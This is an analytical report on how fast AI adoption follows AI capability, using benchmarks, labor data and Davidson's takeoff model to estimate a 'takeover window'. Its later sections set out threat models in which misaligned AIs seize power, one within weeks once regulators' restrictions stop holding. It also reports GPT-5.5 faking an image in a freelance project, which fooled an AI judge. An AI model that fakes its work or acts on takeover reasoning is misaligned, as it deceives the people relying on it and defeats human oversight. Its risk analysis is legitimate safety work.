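AT&T's figures for 1930 and 1940 are enough to fit a logistic curve, assuming that everyone eventually gets a dial telephone. The curve reaches 99% in 1976, close to the actual finish in 1978. But it also shows about 12% of the network using dial in 1919, when AT&T was just starting to install dial telephones. A logistic curve can describe a technology that is already spreading, but it doesn't reliably predict when the spread will begin.

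The logistic curve of technology adoption counts how many people use a technology and ignores how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies don't follow this curve once intensity of use is included. Intensity matters a great deal for jobs, because a company whose staff ask a chatbot one question a week has adopted AI without replacing anyone.

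*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The draft version (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) reported an average of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, so the delay for any particular technology may be far from the average.

Newer technologies have spread faster. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. Part of that fall could be an illusion, since nobody can yet observe a 50-year lag for something invented in 2005. These studies also measure the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country. That includes time before the technology is profitable and leaves out the time between its arrival and its use by most people, so 15 years isn't an estimate of how long AI would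 take to displace workers.

Some AI researchers seem to expect a far longer delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labor. The 69-year gap is weak evidence that researchers expect a lag of that length, because the labor forecast had been 2164 in a survey a year earlier, and changes in how such questions are framed can move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

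### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if the underlying technology improves very quickly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They argue that each of the four stages from invention to diffusion has its own speed limit:

- Inventing new methods takes computing power and a willingness to abandon popular ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades.
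- Turning a method into a product takes practice in the real world. Much of what an organization knows is not written down anywhere, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.
- Adopting a product means changing habits, which people do slowly even when the product is free.
- Diffusion can require new company structures, social norms and laws.

The stages also slow one another down, because products improve when people use them, but people wait for better products before using them much. Narayanan says in his slides that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing.

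If that's right, slow adoption delays capability as well as displacement. An AI that has never worked in an insurance office can't yet do the job, even if it scores well on tests, so the displacement gap is smaller than it looks. The argument is strongest for work that depends on unwritten knowledge and weaker for programming, where an AI can write code, run it and see whether it works without waiting for a customer.

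Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people will run out of work, because when machines make something cheap, people move on to tasks that machines can't do. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising and directing AI. If so, the displacement date might never come.

A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), responds to the view that AI is already spreading at record speed. It argues that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently had only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of users tried one on any given day. These figures are now old, but the distinction still holds.

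They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself recursively, and their original essay explicitly leaves out military AI. Both exceptions are important to whether AI could seize power. They also say that their economic argument is largely separate from their argument that AI will be controllable. A reader could therefore accept that AI will spread slowly but doubt that people can control it, and those two views together make up most of the case for a takeover window.

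### Why AI might spread faster

The most important argument that AI could shorten the delay is that it can do its own integration work. AT&T had to reorganize its business around a switch that could do only one thing. *Lab vs. Life*, in its summary of the case for a faster transition, suggests that a capable AI might instead adapt to the job as it is. The AI could read the manuals, listen to recorded calls, clean up old records and write the software that connects one system to another. It could also take over an operator's whole job, including the lookups and billing tickets, so the company wouldn't have to divide that work up again.

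Unwritten knowledge might also be less of an obstacle. Each new employee spends months learning how an office works, but once one AI has learned it, the company can copy that AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has imagined Google making a million copies of AI versions of its star engineers, with their judgment and unwritten knowledge intact.

AI also reaches people through software they already use. Electrification needed power lines and motors, and dial service needed a new telephone in every home. An office worker already has a computer and an internet connection, and her employer's software supplier can add AI in an update. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one step, but think it probably speeds up diffusion only slightly, because people still have to learn what the tool is good for.

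New firms could avoid reorganization. A new insurer, for example, has no old records to clean, departments to merge or staff to lay off. If AI can do most of the work, the firm can design every process for AI from the start and expand by renting more computers. An established insurer might need years to catch up and may lose its customers in the meantime.

That threat should grow as AI improves. A company can ignore a tool that cuts costs by 5%, but if the tool cuts them by 60%, competitors that use it can charge half as much and still make money. Countries face similar pressure, since one with few regulations could attract business from the rest. And some companies will break the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

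The history of the telephone industry suggests that we shouldn't count too much on new competitors to speed up adoption. Small independent companies were using Strowger's switches well before AT&T installed its own, yet AT&T served nearly 80% of American telephones in 1932. The comparison is imperfect, because telephone customers had a special reason to want the largest network, but new companies in other industries also need time to acquire customers, licenses and a reputation.

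### Which delays would better AI remove?

More capable AI would help with every cause of delay, but by very different amounts.

| Cause of delay | What better AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Redesigning work | Plan the changes and write the software | Agreement among managers, suppliers and customers |
| Complementary investment | Clean data, train staff, design equipment | Building and paying for physical equipment |
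| Rare failures | Make fewer mistakes | Proving that it makes fewer |
| Cost of checking | Check the work of other AI systems | The need for someone to answer for mistakes |
| Liability and regulation | Prepare applications and evidence | Decisions by courts, regulators and legislatures |
| Old equipment | Make replacements cheaper | Construction time and machines that still work |
| Workers' resistance | Make strikes less effective | Votes, lobbying and professional licensing |

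Speeding up most steps could still leave much of the delay. Suppose a hospital needs three years to prepare its software and records, then two years to get approval. An AI that does the preparation ten times faster cuts that to about four months, but the hospital still waits more than two years in total. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI often speeds up parts of a process that weren't holding it back. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious to everyone.

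Trust also takes time, partly for statistical reasons. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in a million cases, one needs to observe about three million cases without a failure. A service that handles a million cases a day can do that in three days, while one that handles 8,000 a day needs about a year. Popular software can therefore earn trust much faster than a surgical robot. The calculation holds only if the system keeps behaving as it did during the trial, which a misaligned AI might not do.

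As with Yudkowsky's argument about bureaucracy, a lot depends on the industry. Office work needs little new equipment, and AI could do much of the reorganizing itself, so "decades" looks too long there if AI becomes able to work without constant checking. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger where adoption requires changing a law or building something. But the displacement date depends only on how soon the industries that adopt AI faster add up to half of all wages.

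Faster integration could also widen the displacement gap for a while. By Davidson's test, AI can't yet do a job if the necessary changes would take more than a year of determined effort. Once AI can make those changes itself, the job counts as one AI could displace, even if a licensing board won't let AI do it for another ten years. Better AI would then bring the capability date forward by more than the displacement date.

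The companies that build AI face few of these delays. Their employees already work in software, they can test most results quickly, and they don't need a license to let an AI write code or run experiments. AI could be doing much of the work there while the hospital is still waiting for approval.

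## How far does realized displacement trail capability in 2026?

The displacement gap in 2026 could be very large or quite small, depending on how one measures what AI can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the first half of the year, did at least as well as a professional on 85% of the tasks in one test of paid work, but on 6% of the projects in another. Realized displacement is easier to estimate because it is low on nearly every measure, although it has probably affected young workers and freelancers somewhat.

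### What AI can do

The 85% comes from GDPval, a test of office work built by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). OpenAI chose 44 mostly digital occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and had experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a client using a price list and the relevant international standards. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human's without being told which is which, though they could sometimes guess because Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

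When OpenAI published the test in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI later reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5. If someone spent an hour checking each result, slightly less than the graders needed, and a professional redid the 15% of tasks where the AI's work was worse, the average time per task would still fall from seven hours to about two.

But GDPval's tasks start after someone has worked out what needs doing and gathered the files. OpenAI also left out physical work, along with tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or talking to people. Such tasks are a large part of most office jobs.

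Newer models aren't always better at these tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own version of GDPval, compares models using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September, scored about 45 points below OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With a gap of that size, judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time.

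The 6% comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025), which collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. One freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

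The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 now succeeds on 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement comes from a better setup, which now gives agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticizes their drafts. Brand and Burnham (2026), in the research group Epoch AI's review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that agents in some of the original runs had an hour and little of the software they needed.

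Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leans toward design, video and music, where AI is relatively weak, because evaluators have to be able to see or hear the result. It also excludes jobs with direct client contact, such as tutoring and customer service. Customer service is one of the occupations where AI has made the most progress, and a low RLI score is little evidence of what AI can do there.

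A third study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers far more kinds of work. Workers rated AI answers to more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They used a scale of 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. Across 41 models, 60% of answers scored 7 or more. The share ranged from about 50% for legal tasks to 69% for the written side of installation and repair work.

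They wanted to know whether AI progress comes in waves, where a model suddenly becomes able to do a whole group of tasks, or as a tide that lifts everything gradually. If *T* is the number of minutes a person needs for the task, their estimate for all the models together is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀ *T*))

This gives success rates of 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task, so making a task ten times longer hardly matters. An earlier study of software and research tasks by Kwa and colleagues (2025) found a much steeper decline, and estimated that the same increase would cut a 60% success rate to about 34%. The Center for AI Safety found no decline with length on the Remote Labor Index, so the steep decline may be specific to technical work.

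The best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025, the latest period covered. If that pace continued, they would reach 88–97% on most of the tasks by 2030, which Mertens and colleagues regard as a fast scenario. The 70% applies only to tasks where a language model seemed likely to save at least 10% of the time, and the researchers put all the necessary information in the prompt and limited answers to 700 words. The best models never reached an 80% success rate in the study on tasks longer than about five minutes.

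| Test | Kind of work | Earlier best score | Latest best score | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Office documents, about 7 hours each | 47.6% | 84.9% | Working out what is needed, dealing with people |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, about 29 hours each on average | 2.5% | 15.8% | Client contact, work that evaluators can't easily view |
| Crashing Waves | Written tasks, mostly 1–10 hours | 60% | 70% (1.5-hour tasks, late 2025) | Handling files and software, long answers |

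Results for the newest models on long professional tasks fall between these extremes. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a score of 77.4%, but its pass rate is only 45.9%. The score presumably gives partial credit. An employer who wants to replace someone cares more about the pass rate, because a person has to finish whatever the AI leaves undone.

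None of these tests matches Davidson's definition, which allows up to a year of adjustment. GDPval overstates what AI could automate, because a person has already done the preparation. The Remote Labor Index probably understates it for the work it covers, because a company with a year to adjust could build tools and examples for its own projects.

Brand and Burnham argue that even perfect benchmark scores wouldn't mean AI had automated whole jobs. They expect people to spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. That seems right for GDPval, where each task is a day's work from a much larger job, but less convincing for the Remote Labor Index, because a finished project is most of what a freelancer sells. An AI that successfully completed nearly all of those projects would leave freelancers to find clients and handle revisions.

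### How much organizations use it

Personal use has spread quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch, faster than people adopted the personal computer or the internet.

Businesses have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth of firms said yes. It then began asking about AI in any business function, so a plumber who uses a chatbot to write emails now counts. Combining the two series therefore shows a sudden jump in adoption that comes mostly from the new wording. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that adoption measured by the new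 question alone rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. One would expect this if companies are still reorganizing, but also if the agents don't work very well.

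Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compares possible and actual use more directly. For each occupation, it gives the share of tasks that a language model could in theory speed up and the share for which people were using Claude at work. In computer and mathematical jobs, these were 94% and 33%. The 61-point difference probably overstates the displacement gap, because speeding up a task is much easier than doing it without human help, and the data on use mostly miss people who prefer a competitor's product.

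### How much work people have lost

The clearest sign of displacement in the wider economy is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 study of American payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of their peers. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19%.

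AI may not be responsible for all of that. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The group is also small. If people in their early twenties hold 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them is about 1.5% of the occupation's jobs. The shortfall could still matter a lot later, because companies that stop hiring juniors will eventually run short of senior staff and have more reason to automate senior work too.

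Danish records show an even smaller effect. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to administrative data on pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, or a little over an hour a week. The study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, so the study is better evidence about chatbots than about the systems of 2026.

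Freelance marketplaces should show displacement sooner because a client can stop hiring without laying anyone off. *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA that followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7%. A freelancer's education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the posted hourly rate became more useful. Freelancers can therefore lose bargaining power while keeping most of their work, which a count of lost jobs would not measure.

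Other research on freelancers finds changes in the work itself. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, reports larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe this, and demand could still be falling elsewhere on the site. In *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) built a model that predicted high disruption in writing, transcription, virtual assistance and software development, then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi, who described new ways of working and tougher competition. The sample is too small to estimate how many freelancers lost work.

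Software developers are among the heaviest users of AI, but much of the gain in coding doesn't reach customers. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. These developers had already adopted AI, so slow adoption can't explain why their extra code led to so few extra releases.

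### AI companies are further along

The gap looks smaller inside the companies that build AI. Anthropic (2026) reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic added that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

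These figures need some caution because Anthropic has a commercial interest in them and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude was leading. Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. The 26% is more informative than the 80% because it is about who directs the work, but neither measures how many people Anthropic would otherwise have hired. OpenAI's account of its own agents is more modest in one respect, since more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in, as Help Net Security reported in September 2026.

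Even so, other businesses use AI far less. The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user if it used AI for anything in a two-week period, and fewer than a quarter of firms qualify. National averages are therefore a poor guide to how much AI does at a leading developer, where the systems most likely to be dangerous appear first.

Developers also have access to abilities that their customers don't. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organizations, with wider access to follow within days, but OpenAI withheld some abilities for longer. In tests without the usual safeguards, Astra turned known software flaws into working attacks on every task in one benchmark, and experts found that it could use previously unknown flaws to break into well-defended browsers. The released version refuses to write such attacks, though OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions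 gradually for people defending computer systems.

A security firm that would pay for those hacking abilities can't buy them yet, however quickly it reorganizes. The developer has created this displacement gap on purpose, which seems sensible because attackers could do a great deal of damage with the same skills. But it makes public use an especially poor guide to AI's hacking ability, which matters more for a takeover than its ability to process invoices.

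### Slow adoption, failure or high cost?

Displacement may be low because employers are slow to adopt AI that would already pay for itself, because AI still fails at too much of the job, or because it costs too much. Only slow adoption is a diffusion lag, since by Davidson's test AI that fails or costs too much can't yet displace a worker.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this:

share of work displaced = share AI can do × share of that where AI is cheaper × share of that where employers have switched

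Each row below uses invented numbers, and in all of them AI has displaced 2% of work.

| Main obstacle | AI can do | AI is cheaper for | Employers have switched for | Displaced | Displacement gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 50% | 80% | 5% | 2% | 38 points |
| Failure | 5% | 80% | 50% | 2% | 2 points |
| High cost | 50% | 5% | 80% | 2% | 0.5 points |

Employment data alone would not distinguish these economies. In the first, AI could profitably do 40% of all work, and employment might change very quickly once employers adopted it. In the other two, employers have already automated at least half of the work worth automating, and further displacement requires better or cheaper AI.

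AI errors probably explain more of the gap between capability and displacement than the GDPval scores suggest, because a job is a long series of tasks. If an AI succeeds at each task 70% of the time and the tasks are independent, it will get through ten in a row less than 3% of the time. With a 95% success rate on each task, it would still get through all ten only about 60% of the time. Someone can catch the errors, but then the employer has to keep paying that person.

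Companies also can't simply hand the checking to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it on older models, for which it gave about the right success rate. But the judge estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded on 17.9% of projects, nearly three times the human evaluators' figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design that wasn't in its 3D model. To catch this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in the right software, which current AI is bad at.

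Freelance work also suggests that displacement is low more because AI fails at the work than because adoption is slow. A client on Upwork can try AI first and hire a person if it doesn't work, without merging departments or retraining staff. If AI could already do most of these projects, demand should have collapsed, but it fell by only about 7% even in the most exposed categories. The comparison with the Remote Labor Index is loose, because the index leans toward media work and the exposed categories suit language models. Still, there is little sign of a huge amount of work that AI could take over immediately.

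Cost helps explain the gap between capability and displacement in some kinds of work, but it is a weak explanation for office work. Astra produced 5.1 million tokens (the chunks of text in which AI companies measure use) across the 122 tasks in Agents' Last Exam. At OpenAI's list price of $50 per million, that is about $2 per task. Charges for the text the model reads would add to this, but a professional would still cost far more. Setting up the system and checking its work are larger expenses than running it.

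For freelance media projects, the price of the AI itself can be a problem. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Ignoring the cost of checking, a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails will save money only if

AI's success rate × freelancer's price > cost of the AI attempt

At a 15.8% success rate, an AI attempt that uses the full $150 is worthwhile only if the freelancer's price is above about $950, nearly five times the median. At a 75% success rate, that threshold would fall to $200. These figures somewhat overstate the cost of using AI, because many attempts don't use the whole budget and a client could learn which projects suit AI. But they show that failed attempts raise the cost of each success, so more reliable models would also be cheaper to use.

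Slow adoption seems to matter most where AI already works and some firms have switched while similar ones haven't, as in customer support and a good deal of programming. Anthropic is a useful comparison because it faces few of the usual delays. If Claude leads about a quarter of research and development there, the remaining three quarters is more likely to reflect what AI can't yet do well than slow adoption. The difference between Anthropic and an ordinary software company is a better measure of slow adoption, though an imperfect one, because the ordinary company may have older code, messier records and work that is harder to check.

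My reading of all this would be different if the only evidence were GDPval.

The gap looks substantial in a few occupations and much smaller across the economy as a whole if we consider that test alongside the freelance results and the poor reliability that Mertens and colleagues found. The test alone would make slow adoption look like the main obstacle to automation almost everywhere.

### What data would settle it

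The most useful study would follow the same tasks inside many companies and record how often AI finishes them without help, what it costs including setup and checking, and how many hours people still spend on them. Existing research usually measures only one of these. Mertens and colleagues measured how often AI succeeded, but not whether companies adopted it. Payroll records track employment and don't show whether AI could have done the work of the jobs that were lost.

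Some cheaper comparisons would also help:

- **New firms against old ones.** If startups that design their work around AI produce as much as established companies with half the staff, the established companies are slow. If startups need nearly as many people, AI probably can't do the jobs yet.
- **Price cuts.** When a developer makes the same model much cheaper, a surge in use for whole jobs would point to cost. Little change would point to one of the other two explanations.
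- **Rehiring.** Companies that replace staff with AI and then hire people again for the same work have learned that it fails or costs too much. Gartner's prediction that half the companies blaming AI for customer service cuts will rehire by 2027 is therefore worth checking.
- **Old models.** If companies keep finding new work for a model whose abilities and price haven't changed, they are still catching up with what it could do on the day it came out.

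## When does the gap leave a window for takeover, and which threat then comes first?

Even perfect data on the displacement gap wouldn't show whether there will be a takeover window, because that also depends on when an AI becomes able to seize power. It helps to give the three dates from the start of the report a letter each:

- **L** is the capability date, when AI could displace most labor.
- **D** is the displacement date, when it has done so.
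- **X** is the takeover date, when takeover-capable AI first exists.

The diffusion lag is D − L, and the takeover window is D − X, if that is positive. Since D − X is the same as (D − L) + (L − X),

takeover window = diffusion lag + head start

The head start, L − X, is how long AI has been able to take over by the time it can do most jobs. It is negative if AI can do most jobs before it can take over.

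A long lag in adoption isn't enough to leave a window for takeover, because AI might become able to take over only after D.

A long lag isn't necessary either. Suppose that taking over depends mostly on hacking, persuasion and planning, which AI masters in 2032. Half of all paid work stays out of its reach until 2040, because so much of that work needs capable robots. Even if every employer then switched overnight, there would be an eight-year window. (An AI without robots might also find it harder to take over, in which case X would be later too.)

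The takeover also takes time. If it takes *k* years, the AI has to start at least *k* years before D to finish while people still do most of the work, so it has D − X − *k* years in which to start. A takeover that takes six months would shorten a ten-year window only slightly, but would leave no spare time in a six-month window.

After D, the window is closed, but a misaligned AI could still seize power, and might do so more easily with AI running most of the economy. By then, though, people would already have lost most of their paid work and whatever influence came with it.

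### An example with invented dates

Suppose L is 2028 and AI has displaced 10% of paid work by 2029. Assume that displacement then follows a logistic curve, and let *T* be the number of years it takes to go from 10% to 90%. The share of work that AI has displaced in year *t* is

share displaced = 1 ÷ (1 + 9^(1 − 2(*t* − 2029)/*T*))

This gives 10% in 2029, 50% after *T*/2 years and 90% after *T* years. The table compares slow adoption (*T* = 10) with fast adoption (*T* = 3) for three possible takeover dates.

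| X | Years from 10% to 90% | D | Share displaced at X | Takeover window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 2034 | 4% | 7 years |
| 2027 | 3 | mid-2030 | under 1% | 3.5 years |
| 2030 | 10 | 2034 | 15% | 4 years |
| 2030 | 3 | mid-2030 | 32% | half a year |
| 2032 | 10 | 2034 | 29% | 2 years |
| 2032 | 3 | mid-2030 | 90% | none |

The length of the window depends on when takeover-capable AI arrives, as well as on L and the speed of adoption. L is 2028 in every row, but with slow adoption the window can last from two to seven years.

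In this example, the window is 2029 + *T*/2 − X. Each year of delay in X shortens the window by a year, and each year added to the adoption time *T* lengthens it by six months. A one-year error in X therefore matters twice as much as a one-year error in *T*, but people disagree about *T* by decades.

Before 2029, the fast curve is, surprisingly, lower than the slow one. Projected back to 2026, the fast curve has AI displacing about 0.1% of work, while the slow curve has it displacing about 3%. Very low displacement today is therefore compatible with a short window, because displacement might start late and then spread quickly.

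The logistic curve is used for convenience, and it can be badly wrong about when adoption starts, as with AT&T's switches. Using it also means assuming that displacement eventually reaches 90%. If laws and customers' preferences permanently kept displacement at 40%, D would never arrive, and the window would stay open indefinitely after X.

### How quickly could AI go from some jobs to all of them?

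Davidson's model is one of the most detailed attempts to estimate how quickly AI will become able to do people's work. It considers only cognitive tasks, and estimates the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of them and when it could automate all of them. Davidson calculates this time much as one would for a journey, by dividing distance by speed.

The distance is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms, so doubling the algorithms' efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, but he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and he guesses that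 two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of brain size and IQ suggest a factor closer to 100.

The speed is how quickly the effective compute in the largest training run grows:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

In a simple version with only human researchers, it roughly triples every year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. A more careful treatment of investment makes that about 12 years. But AI would be helping with the research by then. If AI automates half of the tasks in a research project, people can concentrate on the other half and get through twice as much. If there are also far more AIs than there were people doing the automated half, output could rise up to eightfold. In general, when AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, Davidson's best guess is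 that output rises by a factor between

1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³

This help shortens the 12 years to about five. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs, and the median was 2.9 years. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years, and a tenth took more than 12.5. His own estimate, which allows for things the model omits, is also about three years but even less certain.

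In Davidson's model, the median date at which AI could automate all cognitive work was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years. These dates depend heavily on how much computation the final system needs. When Davidson reduced his median estimate of that amount by a factor of 100,000, the date moved to about 2034 and the takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. He published the model in 2023, so its dates are less useful now than its account of what makes a takeoff fast.

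The model assumes that people use AI as soon as it works. It also cannot predict when an AI could overpower humanity. It therefore helps with L, but not with D or X.

### What Davidson expects for D and X

Davidson estimates the other two dates by judgment. In his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects capabilities takeoff, from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all, to take about three years. If AI is aligned, he expects impact takeoff to be slower, with about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and AI doing more than 95%. He expects the usual delays and resistance from workers, and he also expects people to be wary of handing over nearly all decisions.

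He isn't confident about this. Developers might keep their best systems private while those systems speed up research, then release superhuman AI to everyone at once. An aligned superhuman AI might also persuade regulators to approve it quickly. He expects the use of AI within AI research to keep up with its ability.

As for X, he expects AI to be able to perform over 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably over 85%, before it could disempower humanity. So he thinks AI probably has no head start, and that any window has to come from slow adoption.

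His numbers allow a rough estimate of the window, though he doesn't make one himself. If AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks at the start, and its abilities rise in a straight line to 100% three years later, it reaches 85% after about 2.4 years, so we can place X there. If employers immediately use AI for the first 20% of tasks, and use then follows a logistic curve to 95% ten years after the start, use passes 50% after 3.2 years. The window therefore lasts about ten months.

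That is close to a minimum, because employers wouldn't start immediately. If they took three years to reach 20%, the window would be almost four years. If a takeover also required superintelligence, which Davidson expects within about a year of AI that can do every cognitive task, the window would be a little over two years. The estimate covers only cognitive tasks. D means the date when AI would have displaced most work if no takeover interrupted it.

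Davidson also gives a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that pays for labor, so $3 trillion is roughly 6% of the work. A window exists if AI has displaced less than half of the work, so his probability for some window should be higher than 15%, perhaps much higher.

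He doesn't go above 15% for the more extreme case mainly because AI able to do 6% of cognitive tasks is far less capable than AI able to do 85%, which leaves time for weaker systems to make money. Companies also train AI to be economically useful, not to take over the world. He calls the 15% especially non-robust. But in his report's summary he says it's plausible that an AI able to kill everyone will arrive before AI adds even $10 trillion a year.

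### When regulation delays D but not X

If AI is misaligned, Davidson expects impact takeoff to be *faster* than capabilities takeoff. This follows from the case in the *Takeoff speeds report* in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy.

Suppose AI becomes able to do most work in 2028 and to take over in 2032. Regulators block nearly all uses of it, so in 2032 it does 2% of paid work. Its abilities have improved over several years, but its effects have hardly grown. Then a group of misaligned AIs concludes that it can take over, and the regulators' restrictions no longer hold it back. AI's influence on the world goes from almost none to nearly total within weeks.

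The scenario needs regulators who are strict about AI's use but lax about its development. A ban on AI doctors delays D but has little effect on X unless the lost revenue slows AI companies. Limits on training would delay X, but regulators might not impose them.

Some evidence points to a middle course. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey of AI experts and *superforecasters* (people with very good forecasting records), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models that were already on sale. Such rules keep a model away from customers and attackers, but the developer can still use it internally.

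### Three questions in place of one

People often ask which comes first, AI transforming the economy or AI taking over. This combines three questions that can have different answers.

- **Which capability?** AI may become able to do AI research, most paid work and a takeover in any order.
- **Which real-world change?** Growth could speed up, workers could lose their jobs, or people could come to rely on AI for their judgments, and any of these could happen without the other two.
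- **Which point of no return?** For a sudden takeover, it could come at X or earlier, as Kokotajlo argued. For gradual disempowerment, it could come well before D if people have already handed over the decisions that matter.

For example, someone might expect AI to automate AI research in 2029, the last real chance to prevent a takeover to pass in 2031, most jobs to disappear by 2034 and the takeover to happen in 2036. She would agree with those who think the economy will change before a takeover, and with Kokotajlo that by the time the economy changes, it will be too late to prevent one.

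### Will other changes come before superintelligence?

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* describes three possible paths, which put the dates in different orders.

1. In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly. Superintelligence, possibly a misaligned one, arrives in a world much like today's. X comes long before D, so there is a window.
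2. In a *turbocharged economy*, AI speeds up growth in many industries and puts large numbers of people out of work. People learn by trial and error to manage AI agents that are about as capable as humans. An intelligence explosion begins later. If enough work has gone by then, there is no window.
3. In *epistemics first*, people start to rely on AI to find information, make decisions and coordinate with one another. They might keep their jobs throughout. Depending on how well this goes, they would be much better at spotting a dangerous AI or much easier to mislead.

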